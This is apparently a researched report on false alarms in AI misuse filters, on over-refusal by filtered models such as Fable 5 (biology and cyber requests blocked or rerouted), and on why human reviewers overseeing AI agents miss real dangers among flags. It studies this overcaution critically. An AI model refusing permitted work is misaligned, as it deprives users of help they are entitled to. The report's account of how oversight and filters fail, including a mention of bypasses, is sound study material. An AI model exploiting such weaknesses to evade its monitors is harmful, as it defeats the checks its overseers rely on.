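### How a filter scores a conversation

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, describe the design that Anthropic's filters grew out of. The team writes a list of plain-language rules, called a constitution, that names forbidden content (such as purifying restricted chemicals) and permitted content (such as high-school chemistry). A language model then writes example requests and answers for each category, and the team trains two classifiers on them.

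One classifier scores the user's request, and the other scores the answer while the model is writing it. After each token (a word or part of a word), the second classifier estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful, and the filter stops the answer if the estimate passes the threshold. A single mistaken high score is therefore enough to cause a false alarm in a long, harmless answer.

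*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), the successor to this system, changed the training to make such errors rarer. It averages the score over 16 tokens, so one odd word can't trigger the filter. It also changes how the classifier learns from training labels, which apply to whole conversations. If two answers start with the same harmless paragraph and only one goes on to something dangerous, ordinary training would teach the classifier to rate that paragraph as 50% likely to be dangerous. The new method gives little weight to passages the classifier rates as harmless, and heavily penalizes it for confidently rating a passage as dangerous in a conversation that stays harmless.

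### From 44% of traffic to under 1%

The 2025 prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, because the team had prioritized catching dangerous requests. An improved version refused about 1.74%, after the team added many more permitted uses to the rules, recalibrated the thresholds and trained on more varied examples. The rules for both versions covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

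The later version also let fewer dangerous answers through in an automated test, so a higher threshold alone can't explain the improvement. But that test reused requests that human testers had written for the prototype. The testers spent more than 3,000 hours on the prototype, which refused 44% of traffic, and nobody had made a comparable effort against the later version, which refused 1.74%.

Sharma and colleagues also trained a filter with narrower rules that covered only chemical weapons. In a random sample of 5,000 conversations, it raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 more refusals. Because the sample is small, the true increase could be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.6 points. The system blocked 95% of disguised dangerous requests with the filter, compared with 14% without it.

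The team chose thresholds that caught as many dangerous requests as possible while keeping false alarms within set limits. For example, the filter could add at most 0.5 points to the refusal rate on longer conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. Designers of security alert filters usually do the opposite and cap the share of real threats that the filter may lose.

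The average also doesn't show which subjects the false alarms affect most. Refusals increased more noticeably for chemistry questions, which probably made up few of the sampled conversations. A chemist could therefore be refused often while the service as a whole reported a rate below 1%.

### A cheap first stage and a stronger second

The successor system screens all traffic with a probe, a very simple classifier that reads the main model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while producing an answer). The model computes these anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation. If the probe's score passes a first threshold, a larger classifier examines the conversation, and the system bases its decision on a weighted average of the two scores.

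As in Claude Code's auto mode, many false alarms are acceptable at the first stage because a flag leads only to a closer look. Cunningham and colleagues ran the system in the background on a month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic from December 2025. The probe sent about 5.5% of the traffic to the second stage, and the system would have refused 0.05%, so the second stage cleared about 99 of every 100 conversations it examined.

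The paper's comparison of four systems suggests that the drop from 0.38% to 0.05% is not the achievement of this two-stage design. Testers tried to get dangerous answers out of each system, and the team counted a method as a serious miss if it drew substantial answers to more than five of the test questions.

| System | Requests refused in ordinary traffic | Serious misses per 100,000 test attempts | Computing cost, with the old design as 100 |
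|---|---|---|---|
| Old design, with separate classifiers for request and answer | 0.073% | 1.9 | 100 |
| One classifier that reads the answer together with the request | 0.038% | 0.9 | 150 |
| Small classifier first, then a larger one | 0.036% | 0.9 | 28 |
| Probe first, then a larger classifier | 0.050% | 0.5 | 3.5 |

The rebuilt old design already refused only 0.073%, so most of the drop came before the team added a second stage. One likely reason is that the researchers now set their thresholds to refuse about 0.1% of WildChat conversations, a stricter limit than in 2025. Reading the answer together with the request then roughly halved both refusals and misses. The second stage mainly reduced computing costs, and the final system refuses slightly more than the two before it. It has the fewest misses, but that lead is uncertain because the last three rows of the table contain only eight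 misses in total.

The probe and the larger classifier work well together because they tend to make different mistakes. Their scores agreed less closely than those of two ordinary classifiers, and together they caught more than either did alone. People and the classifier had little of this advantage in Anthropic's experiment with planted commands.

Google has tested a similar arrangement. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes a probe with two thresholds, which passes the cases between them to a language model that uses more compute. The developers can widen or narrow the gap between the thresholds to control how much compute the system uses. They also explicitly targeted false alarms in training, including those on harmless requests that closely resemble harmful ones.

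Even if a filter refused only 0.05% of requests, a service with a million requests a day would refuse 500 of them. If ten of the million were dangerous and the filter caught them all, its precision would be 2%.

### Fable 5 and the safety margin

Anthropic accepted far more false alarms in June 2026, when it released Claude Fable 5. Fable 5 is the same model as Mythos 5, which the company gives only to selected partners, with added filters for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. When a filter flagged a request, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered it instead. At launch, Anthropic reported that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions and admitted that the safeguards were stricter than ideal.

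Rates per session and rates per request aren't directly comparable. If a typical session had 20 requests, 5% of sessions would correspond to about 0.26% of requests, which is still five times the rate of the filter tested in December.

Most of this increase was deliberate. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin" of requests that the company blocks even though it knows they are probably harmless, so that fewer dangerous ones get through. Fable 5's margin was much larger than any earlier model's, and it covered almost everything in biology.

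Anthropic then made the cyber filter stricter after a single reported miss. Three days after the launch, the US government applied export controls to both models because researchers at Amazon had found a way past Fable's filter. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone. It argued that the researchers had obtained only routine defensive work, which weaker models could also do. Even so, it trained a new classifier that blocks the reported method in over 99% of cases, and admitted that it flags harmless coding and debugging more often. Fable 5 returned on July 1.

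Anthropic later published a list of what the cyber filter should block. The filter should always block clearly criminal work, such as ransomware, and should also block riskier professional work, such as testing a client's defenses by breaking in. It should allow ordinary debugging and log analysis. The company says the filter still blocks a large fraction of the work in between, which is low-risk and mostly helps defenders, such as scanning publicly accessible systems.

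A better classifier can't fix every false alarm on riskier professional work, because a hired security tester and a criminal may send exactly the same request. They differ only in who they are and whether the system's owner has agreed. The filter has the same problem as the security rule that can't distinguish a thief's copying from an administrator's backup.

In August, Anthropic cut the biology requests that Fable passes to a weaker model by about 85%, according to its own tests. It had rewritten the rules to describe harmless uses in detail, asked experts to comment and retrained the classifier. Questions about symptoms, lab results and schoolwork now mostly get through. Anthropic checked that the new classifier would still "generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research, but it gave no hit rate, so it is unknown whether the classifier now misses more of those requests.

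Virology, toxicology and molecular design remained blocked after the update, so Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* advises against using the model for professional biology research and drug development. The update helped these researchers least, although they have the most to gain from the model's abilities in biology.

Opus 5 has no such biology filter, because Anthropic considers it less capable than Fable 5 at the long research tasks that could create serious danger. The more capable Opus 5.5 has a filter similar to Fable's, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*. An innocent toxicology question that Opus 5 answers may therefore trigger the filter on Opus 5.5, where missing a dangerous request could do more harm.

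### Weaker models, extra checks and verified users

Passing a request to a weaker model hurts the user less than refusing it. Someone who asks Fable 5 an ordinary health question and gets an answer from Opus may lose very little. A developer can therefore tolerate more false alarms than if each one ended the conversation. A person with bad intentions still gets only the weaker model's help.

After the filter switches a conversation to the weaker model, the conversation stays there until the user changes it back, and the filter may then flag the same request again. The filter also checks everything the model reads, including files and search results, so a document the user didn't write can trigger a switch. Software that uses Fable through Anthropic's API gets a refusal instead of a switch, unless its developer has set up a fallback.

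OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* (2026) describes the first model the company treated as highly capable in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* explains that classifiers send suspicious traffic to the less capable GPT-5.2 and may occasionally flag legitimate work, even work unrelated to security. Users could get the newer model back by verifying their identity. The company recognized that this wouldn't suit everyone and planned to check individual requests instead of whole accounts in most cases.

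For GPT-5.6, a flag may only delay the answer. OpenAI runs an additional automated check, then either continues the answer or withholds it. Users who don't want to wait can choose a faster, less capable model. But an account with many suspicious requests may temporarily face the extra check on every request, so a security researcher who sets off several false alarms could also have to wait for answers unrelated to security or biology.

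Both companies also offer "trusted access", which relaxes the filters for people or organizations that they have vetted. Vetting can establish who is asking and for what purpose, which the wording of a request can't. Anthropic has one verification program for cyber defenders and another for life science organizations, so a biologist working alone would apparently still face the full filters. Verification can't guarantee good intentions, and anyone who passes it faces a weaker filter.

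### What outsiders could confirm

Anthropic measured nearly all of these rates itself, on traffic that nobody else can examine. Reviewers for ICLR, a machine learning conference, assessed the methods in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, but they would have had to take the traffic figures on trust. OpenAI has given no figure for its rerouting, which it expects to affect "a very small portion of traffic".

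It is also unclear how many of the refusals were mistakes. Anthropic describes the 0.38% as refusals of harmless queries. This description is a reasonable approximation when dangerous requests are rare, but it counts any refused dangerous request in the sample as a false alarm.

Independent testers found much higher rates in particular fields. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, published while Anthropic had suspended the model, collects their results:

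| Test | Flagged or refused |
|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis's index of economically useful tasks | about 8% of tasks |
| Agents' Last Exam, a set of long tasks for agents | about 35% of tasks |
| Biology and cybersecurity questions at Vals AI | nearly 100% |

Vals AI, a company that tests AI models, also scored Fable 5 on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The score was 93% when Opus 4.8 answered the questions that Fable refused, and 56% when refusals counted as failures, so the filter must have blocked more than a third of the questions. On the company's overall index, counting refusals as failures lowered the score only from 75.1% to 74.9%, which shows that an average over many kinds of work can hide heavy blocking in one field.

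These tests took place before the August update, and biology exam questions are far more common in benchmarks than in ordinary use. The tests are good evidence of what a scientist would have experienced in June, but they don't contradict Anthropic's figure for all sessions.

*BioFirewall* (2026) measured both missed toxins and false alarms by recording how often three Anthropic models refused outright to work with a biological sequence. Claude Sonnet 5 refused 82.8% of the toxin sequences and 37.6% of the harmless ones. Claude Opus 4.8 distinguished them much better, refusing 76.4% of the toxins but only 6.6% of the harmless sequences. Claude Haiku 4.5 refused no sequences of either kind. But if one sequence in a thousand came from a toxin, only about 1% of Opus's refusals would involve toxins. A refusal also doesn't show that the model recognized the toxin, since it may have been reacting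 to the general subject.

Complaints give some idea of who is affected by false alarms. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* lists frequent refusals of harmless science questions among longtime users' concerns about Fable 5. Daniel Vaughan's blog (2026) reports that false alarms from OpenAI's cyber classifier cluster around particular kinds of software development. Developers can use complaints to find harmless uses to add to the rules, but not to estimate the false alarm rate, because people who get a good answer rarely write about it.

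Anthropic's billing policy gives indirect evidence about the remaining false alarms. As of September 2026, it charges for some requests that it blocks before the model has answered, but only in the categories where its false alarm rates are lowest. Those categories include biology but not cybersecurity.

### Harms that nobody has described

These filters have an easier task than a splintering detector because their developers can specify what to look for. The developers can derive training examples from the rules and test the classifier on requests that the rules forbid. The 2025 filter's 95% block rate was measured on variations of ten chemical weapons questions that the team had chosen in advance. A splintering detector would have to flag cases that its developers left out of the rules because nobody had thought of them.

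The rules also helped to reduce false alarms. People had noticed that the filter was blocking requests to interpret lab results, so Anthropic could tell its classifier that these requests are harmless. Nobody can write such exceptions for situations they haven't imagined.

Fable's filters illustrate the difference. Anthropic had long blocked only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons. Then it tested whether Mythos 5 could predict how genetic changes affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell, a useful step in designing gene therapies. The model did better than specialized ones, although Anthropic had not trained it for the task, and the same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus. The narrow list had once adequately covered "help with a biological weapon", but that category might now include work that looked like ordinary medicine.

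Training on the old rules would not have taught a classifier to flag that change. People discovered it by testing the model and concluded they could no longer be certain the narrow list was enough. They had not yet worked out in detail which biology requests were safe to allow, so they launched with a filter that blocked almost all biology requests.

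## How many flags become missed dangers

Misuse filters mostly act without a person. In the other cases someone has to respond to the flags, and a person who receives too many of them may miss a real danger. This is usually called alarm fatigue, a term that covers four different processes. Reviewers may stop believing a detector that is usually wrong (disbelief). They may receive more flags than they have time to read (overload). They may read a flag and fail to see the danger in it because real dangers are so rare (rarity). Or they may lose concentration after hours of work (tiredness). All four appear in a log as a real danger that the reviewer let through, so the log alone can't show which remedy would help.

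### Disbelief

Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, exposed people to alarms of which 25%, 50% or 75% were true. About 90% of the participants matched their response rate to the share of true alarms, so they answered roughly a quarter of the alarms when a quarter were real. The other 10% answered all of the alarms or none.

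Answering alarms only as often as they prove real is a poor strategy for someone who can't tell them apart. If one alarm is worth checking, so are all the others, and a person who answers a random quarter of them misses three-quarters of the real dangers. The detector that makes 10,000 decisions a day sends its reviewer 504 flags, of which 4.5 are real. A reviewer who matched that rate would examine four or five flags a day and find a real breakdown about once every 25 days. This extends the finding far beyond what Bliss and colleagues tested, since their alarms were not nearly always false.

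People with other information do much better. The nurses in Philadelphia usually reached the children who needed them in under a minute, even though only 0.4% of their alarms were actionable.

### Compliance and reliance

Compliance means acting on an alarm when it sounds, and reliance means relaxing and getting on with other work when there is none. In principle, false alarms should damage only compliance and misses should damage only reliance. If a system never misses anything, even one that raises many false alarms, its users can safely ignore the equipment it monitors when no alarm sounds.

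Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested whether people behave this way. They paid 32 students to keep a drifting target centered with a joystick while watching a gauge, and to press a key if the gauge left its safe range. The gauge was deliberately hard to read. Each student completed 80 scored trials of 30 seconds, and the gauge failed in half of them. One group had no alert. A second group had a voice alert that was always right. A third had an alert that caught all 40 failures but also sounded in 32 of the 40 harmless trials. The fourth had an alert that never sounded falsely but missed 32 of the 40 failures. The students knew in advance which kind of error to expect.

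| Group | Seconds to respond to a failure, all trials | Seconds to respond when the alert was correct |
|---|---|---|
| No alert | 0.82 | – |
| Perfect alert | 0.42 | 0.41 |
| Alert with false alarms | 1.91 | 1.69 |
| Alert with misses | 0.88 | 0.37 |

Students whose alert raised false alarms took about twice as long to respond to a failure as students with no alert, and were worse at telling failures from normal readings. They still paid attention to the alerts, confirming 93% of the real ones, but they had started to check each alert against the gauge. Even so, they wrongly accepted about a third of the false ones. Students whose alert missed failures still reacted at full speed when it did sound.

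False alarms also reduced reliance on the alert's silence, even though that silence was always correct. Before any alert sounded, the average error on the joystick task was 243 in the group with false alarms and 182 in the group with misses, compared with roughly 100 to 130 in the other two groups. Students in the false-alarm group were apparently watching the gauge while the alert was silent. Dixon and colleagues suggest that people notice a false alarm at once but may not notice a miss until later, if at all, so false alarms lower their trust in the whole system. With only eight students per group, the difference between 243 and 182 could be due to chance. The evidence that false alarms slow people down is stronger.

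They concluded that false alarms do more damage than misses. That conclusion depends on the students being able to notice misses, which people who use a splintering detector usually can't do. The students could read the gauge themselves, and they caught 95% of the failures the alert missed. The screen also showed them after every trial whether they had been right. A person who oversees an AI agent can't read the roughly 9,500 decisions a day that the detector leaves unflagged, and nobody tells them which ones it should have flagged. As with Axelsson's intrusion detector, the absence of a flag would be correct nearly all the time even if the detector had stopped working. Misses therefore wouldn't make the person rely on it less until one caused visible harm.

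### Overload

Overload would cause misses even if reviewers never lost trust or concentration. At two minutes per flag, a reviewer can examine 240 flags in eight hours. If they choose at random from 504, they leave more than half unread and miss about 2.4 real breakdowns a day. If they instead read all 504, they have just under a minute for each flag and examine it half as well.

*Sorting the Wheat from the Chaff* (Stanton et al.) describes a 1972 experiment by Duncan in which seven alarms came up at once. The skilled operator apparently never used more than four of them, and often only one. Skill seemed to consist of choosing the most probable explanation and checking a few selected readings. This works well for familiar faults, but it fails if the operator leaves out the alarm that matters. The exact numbers deserve little weight, because they come from a single old experiment that Stanton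 et al. report secondhand.

The field evidence is better, although nobody assigned the workloads at random. Clinicians in New York accepted a smaller share of reminders when they received more of them per visit, and nurses in Philadelphia responded faster when they had only one patient.

AI agents could make overload much worse, because they produce work faster than people do. Mitchell and colleagues point out that a reviewer has to follow the agent's plan, its tools and its earlier actions to judge its current action. Reading a flag therefore takes longer as the task gets longer. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) say that multi-agent systems can fail when oversight reaches its limit before people can intervene.

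### Rarity

A reviewer can have enough time, trust the detector, look directly at a real problem and still pass it. This happens more often when real problems are rare, which psychologists who study visual search call the low-prevalence effect. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, had 12 observers look for targets in an artificial baggage-screening task. Each observer completed 2,000 trials in which 1% of the displays contained a target, and 200 trials each at 10% and 50%. According to Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, the miss rate at 1% was about four times the rate at 50%. Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues (2013), in *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners*, found that professional training doesn't remove the effect.

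If a reviewer sees only flagged items, the share of real targets in the queue equals the detector's precision. Our example detector has a precision of 0.9%, so its reviewer's queue is close to the 1% condition.

Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, measured the effect in a working clinic. Over nine months they slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal workload of 14 radiologists. The radiologists had agreed to the study but didn't report recognizing any of the planted cases. Even with the additions, only about 1% of the images they read showed cancer. The radiologists missed 15 of the 50 planted cancers, or 30%. When six of them later read all 100 cases in one sitting, with cancer in half the cases, they missed 12%. All six found the same seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, and at least one of them found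 each of the other eight.

The cancers were the same in both settings, so the images can't explain the difference in misses. But the share of cancers wasn't the only thing that changed, because the six radiologists knew that the second session was a test. Evans and colleagues argue that the radiologists should have been more motivated in the clinic, where the patients seemed real, and that this would have made the difference smaller. The false positive rate was 27% in the test session and 20% in the clinic, a gap that could be due to chance. The pattern fits a shift in the radiologists' own threshold, in which people who rarely see a target demand more evidence before reporting one and stop searching sooner.

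People tend to miss a rare type of target even when other targets are common. In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs analyzed millions of rounds of a smartphone game in which players screen luggage. Players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. CREST, a British center for research on security threats, notes that people searching for a common target and a rare one at the same time still tend to miss the rare one. A review queue full of ordinary mistakes therefore wouldn't keep a reviewer alert to an unusual kind of breakdown.

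Rarity doesn't always lead to more misses. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* reports no increase in misses for rare lesions, even among novices, possibly because the task was fairly easy. Rarity probably matters most when the danger is hard to see, as it would be in a flag about a subtle change in what "consent" covers.

### Tiredness

Vigilance experiments have long shown that people watching for infrequent signals miss some of them, but the signals in those experiments appear only briefly. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* contrasts this with screening, where a complex image stays visible until the expert moves on. An approval prompt also stays on the screen, so the vigilance experiments apply better to a nurse who might not hear a ten-second alarm than to a developer reading a command.

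In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of displays, and concluded that mind wandering was the main reason people missed the rare ones. This makes the effects of tiredness and rarity harder to separate. If a monotonous queue makes the mind wander, even a rested reviewer could lose focus soon after starting a shift.

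Tiredness is a plausible explanation for both the slowdown over a nurse's shift and the decline over Anthropic's test sessions, but not the only one. To isolate its effect, researchers would have to give reviewers the same flags at the same rate and vary only how long they had been on duty.

CREST adds that people form their expectation of a target slowly, and that long-term experience influences them more than the last few cases do. This fits the Philadelphia researchers' suggestion that years of false alarms affect nurses more than those from the last two hours.

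### The cases compared

The following table sets the field cases against the four mechanisms. A dash means that the studies did not measure the quantity.

| Case | Base rate of real problems | Precision | Who responds | What the evidence supports | What it does not support |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bedside monitors (Philadelphia ward) | one actionable alarm per child every 11 hours | 0.4% | nurses | overload; possibly tiredness | disbelief caused by recent false alarms |
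| Drug alerts and reminders | – | about 9% for interaction alerts in one study | doctors | overload | growing used to particular reminders, apart from one of six |
| Sepsis alerts (Epic's first version at Michigan) | 6.6% of stays | 12% of flagged stays | nurses and doctors | no single mechanism | – |
| Air traffic conflict alerts (2009 study) | – | 53% | controllers | none of the four | disbelief |
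| Security alerts | 20 in a million log records in Axelsson's example | 0.01% at one large site | analysts | overload, mostly from analysts' own accounts | – |
| Coding-agent prompts | one planted command per session in Anthropic's test | unknown; users reject 3% of prompts | developers, or a second AI model | disbelief or rarity, from the start of a session | tiredness as the main cause |
| Misuse filters | – | – | mostly software | none of the four, as no person reads most flags | – |

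The studies of air traffic controllers and Philadelphia nurses tested disbelief in alarms most directly, and neither found much of it. But nobody has tested this as directly in people who depend more on the flag itself, such as security analysts, users of coding agents or reviewers of value breakdowns, so the good results may not apply to them. At Guam, disbelief did harm through managers, who restricted a warning that controllers considered unreliable.

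None of the field studies measured the effect of rarity. Anthropic's test comes closest, since each tester saw a single dangerous command among many harmless ones. But the result would be the same whether a tester never read the prompts or read them and missed the danger. Recording how long each prompt stayed open, or whether the tester expanded the command, would help tell these cases apart.

### Matching the remedy to the mechanism

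When reviewers disbelieve flags, the remedy is better precision. In the earlier example, a filter in front of the reviewer raised the share of real flags from 0.9% to about 14%. A reviewer who matched their response rate to that share would come across a real breakdown about every two days instead of every 25. Flags that are easier to check would also help, because the students in the gauge experiment lost time on each doubtful alert.

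When reviewers are overloaded, the developer needs to limit the number of flags they receive to what they have time to check, and decide what the AI does about the rest. If the AI goes ahead with the unreviewed actions, the limit works like a higher threshold, and some breakdowns that the detector caught will get through. If the AI waits, the limit adds to the paralysis. Adding a second reviewer helps less than it would if the two missed things independently. Chen and Howe cite evidence that when one searcher misses a rare target, the other tends to miss it too.

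To reduce fatigue, Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotating reviewers and training them to recognize its signs. Rotation is sensible, but Anthropic's test suggests it would prevent only a few of the misses.

Mitchell and colleagues also want tools to add friction at strategic points, so that people think before they approve. Research on visual search gives some reason to doubt that this would work. Making people wait before they answer, or letting them correct their answer, removes slips of the finger in easy searches, but Chen and Howe found that the misses remain in difficult ones. A confirmation box would therefore help a developer who clicked "approve" by accident, but probably not one who looked at the command and saw nothing wrong. Asking the developer for new information, such as a sentence on what the command will delete, might work better, but these experiments didn't test that.

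### Planted test cases

Planting known targets to make targets less rare is the remedy for rarity with the best evidence. Airports have done this for years with threat image projection, which inserts a recorded X-ray image of a gun or bomb into the image of a passenger's bag. If the screener spots it, the system immediately identifies it as a test. Many countries require the system, and at many airports EU rules require retraining for screeners who find too few of the planted images.

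Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) tested planted targets in the laboratory in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*. In their first experiment, 102 students looked for a letter T among similar shapes, and 10% of 250 displays contained one. Adding 50 planted targets, each followed by feedback, raised the share of real targets that students found, while false alarms stayed very low. In a later eye-tracking experiment with 32 students, the share rose from 68.0% to 75.6%. The students looked sooner at items that resembled the planted targets, but didn't examine more items. A further experiment suggested that planted targets work because people come to expect more targets, and that feedback alone doesn't explain the gain.

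Chen and Howe had less success when they compared planted cases with the Australian practice of having two people read each mammogram, keeping the workload equal. A single reader saw the real images plus enough planted ones to raise the share of targets from 4% to 44%. In their second experiment, which used shapes that resembled tumors, readers found more targets but also raised more false alarms, with no convincing gain in their ability to tell targets from non-targets. Chen and Howe advised against a clinical trial. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven remedies tried earlier. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, and they also increased false alarms.

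The results conflict less than they seem to. Chen and Howe compared planted cases with a second reader, while Becker and colleagues compared them with doing nothing. Becker's targets were also clear letters that students rarely reported by mistake, so a small increase in false alarms would have been hard to detect. Planted cases probably work at least partly by lowering the reviewer's threshold, which is still useful when a miss is much worse than a false alarm.

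Planting can require many extra flags. In Becker's first experiment, planting raised the share of targets from 10% to 25%. To reach 25% in a queue of 504 flags with 4.5 real ones, a developer would have to add about 162 planted flags a day. Reviewing those would take more than five hours. Planting works best combined with better precision, because if a filter first cut the queue to 29 flags, about four planted ones would be enough.

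Reviewers may also learn to recognize planted cases. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) asked 51 screeners to rate 600 planted images from a European airport. The screeners judged 34% to contain a visible flaw or an unrealistic scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The share was 65% when the software had placed the weapon among loose items in a tray, but only 8% when it was in a bag. The airport's screeners found 88% of planted images on average. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites a miss rate as high as 95% for baggage screeners in practice. The two figures come from different tests and places, but the gap between them is a reason not to treat the catch rate for planted cases as the catch rate for real ones.

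In Becker's second experiment, 160 students looked for both a T and an O. When all the planted targets were one letter, students became better at finding that letter but not the other. Chen and Howe describe a similar result from mock luggage, where a water bottle that appeared in 44% of images did not help people find a gun that appeared in 1%. This is the most serious limit for a splintering detector, because developers can plant only the breakdowns they have thought of. If they plant cases in which an agent stretches a user's consent, reviewers may get better at spotting those but no better at spotting a new kind of breakdown. Planted cases can still measure how well reviewers catch the known kinds.

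### Flags that have no agreed answer

The remedies above assume that someone can tell afterwards whether a flag was right. A biopsy can confirm a cancer, and airport staff know which guns they planted. But checking is hard even in medicine. Evans and colleagues cite estimates that between 10% and 35% of breast cancers are missed, with the figure depending partly on whether the person who rechecked the earlier image knew that a cancer had appeared later.

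Splintering flags are harder to judge, because reviewers can agree on every fact and still disagree about whether the concept broke down. Suppose a hospital's AI flags a request to share a dead patient's genetic results with a sister, because the patient had agreed only to "use in my care". One reviewer may think the consent clearly doesn't cover this, so the flag was a false alarm and the AI should have refused. Another may think the patient never considered the question, so the flag was right. No later event will show which reviewer is right.

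A team could have two people review each flag independently and report precision as a range. If each reviewer upholds 10% of the flags but both uphold only 4%, precision is 4% when both must agree and 16% when one is enough. The gap was similar in the study of model specifications, where the two ways of counting differed by a factor of about five. A range that wide makes it hard to tell whether a new version of the detector is better than the old one, unless the same reviewers judge both under the same rule.

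Reviewers' standards can also shift. Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, contrasts the tendency to miss rare targets with the opposite tendency to widen a category as its members become rarer, and studies how feedback affects both. Without feedback, a team whose detector has improved might start to count milder cases as breakdowns and conclude that nothing has changed. Chen and Howe could give their readers feedback only on the planted images, because only those had certain answers. A team reviewing splintering flags could give feedback on cases a panel had already agreed on, but these are by definition the easier ones.

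Disbelief is especially hard to detect under these conditions, because a reviewer who has stopped taking the flags seriously will mark most of them as false alarms. The detector's measured precision then falls, which seems to confirm that the reviewer was right. A second reviewer, who doesn't work through the same queue every day, could check a sample of the dismissed flags without seeing the earlier verdicts. This would at least show whether the two reviewers disagree.

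## Setting the threshold when a miss is catastrophic

Moving a detector's threshold trades false alarms for misses, so somebody has to decide how many false alarms one avoided miss is worth. The standard rule in decision theory sets the threshold using the base rate and how bad each kind of error is. The rule assumes that every flag gets a correct response. If reviewers make more mistakes as flags pile up, following it can let more breakdowns through than a threshold that raises fewer flags.

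### The cost rule

Let M be the extra loss from a miss and F the extra loss from a false alarm, each compared with the right decision. Let b be the base rate of breakdowns. The likelihood ratio L is the probability of the detector's evidence in a real breakdown divided by its probability in a harmless situation.

Before the evidence comes in, the odds of a breakdown are b to 1 − b. Bayes' rule multiplies these odds by L. If p is the resulting probability of a breakdown, letting the action through costs p × M on average, and flagging it costs (1 − p) × F. Flagging is therefore cheaper when

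p / (1 − p) > F / M

The left side equals L × b / (1 − b), so the detector should flag when

L > ((1 − b) / b) × (F / M)

The agent in the earlier example makes 10,000 decisions a day and meets 5 real breakdowns, a base rate of 1 in 2,000. If a miss is a million times worse than a false alarm, the cutoff is 1,999 / 1,000,000, or about 1/500. The detector should let a decision pass only if the evidence is at least 500 times more likely in normal conditions than in a breakdown.

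If a miss is a million times as bad as a false alarm, flagging is the better choice whenever the chance of a breakdown exceeds one in a million. With no evidence either way, the chance is already 1 in 2,000, so the detector has to flag by default and stay silent only when there is strong evidence against a breakdown.

The following table applies the rule to the example detector, assuming the same two bell curves as before.

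| A miss is worse than a false alarm by a factor of | Flag if L is above | Hit rate | False alarms per day | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 50 | 55% | 25 | more than two a day |
| 1,200 | 1.7 | 90% | 500 | one every two days |
| 25,000 | 0.08 | 99% | 2,740 | one every three weeks |
| 1 million | 0.002 | 99.98% | 7,450 | one every three years |
| 1 billion | 0.000002 | nearly 100% | 9,980 | practically none |

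A factor of a million is reasonable. If a false alarm takes two minutes of a reviewer's time, a miss a million times worse is as bad as losing about 17 years of one person's work, and many catastrophes are far worse than that. Reading 7,450 flags a day would take about 31 full-time reviewers, and hiring them would be well worth it under the rule.

The bottom rows are right only if the bell curves are accurate far out in their tails, which no developer could check. Real detectors also have blind spots. The classifier in the lava experiment had no category for lava, and a detector based on disagreement between models would have flagged nothing when all of them wrongly refused to write the vaccine essay. If a breakdown gets the same score as ordinary work, lowering the threshold enough to catch it means flagging the ordinary work too.

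The rule also depends on the base rate. *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions* (Swets, Dawes and Monahan, 2000) gives an example with two thresholds for mammograms. The stricter one finds 80 of 100 cancers and wrongly flags 20 of 100 healthy women, and the more lenient one finds 95 cancers and wrongly flags 50 healthy women. Suppose 50 in every 1,000 women screened have cancer. The lenient threshold then raises about 38 extra false alarms for each extra cancer it finds. If only 5 in 1,000 have cancer, it raises about 400. A doctor who considers a missed cancer 100 times as bad as a false alarm should use the lenient threshold for the first group and the strict one for the second.

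Kaivanto and Steel (2019) likewise conclude that scientists who adjust their standards of evidence to social or moral values cannot set a threshold without considering the base rate. For splintering, the base rate is mostly a guess. If a miss is a million times as bad as a false alarm, and the agent met one breakdown in 20,000 decisions instead of one in 2,000, the cutoff would be ten times higher and false alarms would drop from about 7,450 a day to about 4,500.

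### Infinite costs and dangerous inaction

If we set M to infinity because a catastrophe seems too bad for any finite number, F / M is zero, and the detector should flag any evidence that could conceivably occur in a breakdown. In practice that means flagging every decision, so the detector is no longer useful.

Treating a miss as infinitely bad also makes it impossible to compare imperfect safeguards. A detector that misses half of all breakdowns and one that misses one in a million both have an infinite expected loss, so the calculation gives no reason to choose the better one.

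Stopping can be catastrophic too. Suppose a hospital's AI orders antibiotics for suspected sepsis and holds some orders for human review. By the earlier estimate, each hour of delay raises mortality by 4%, so a needless hold can kill a patient. If a death counts as an infinite loss, F and M are both infinite and their ratio is undefined.

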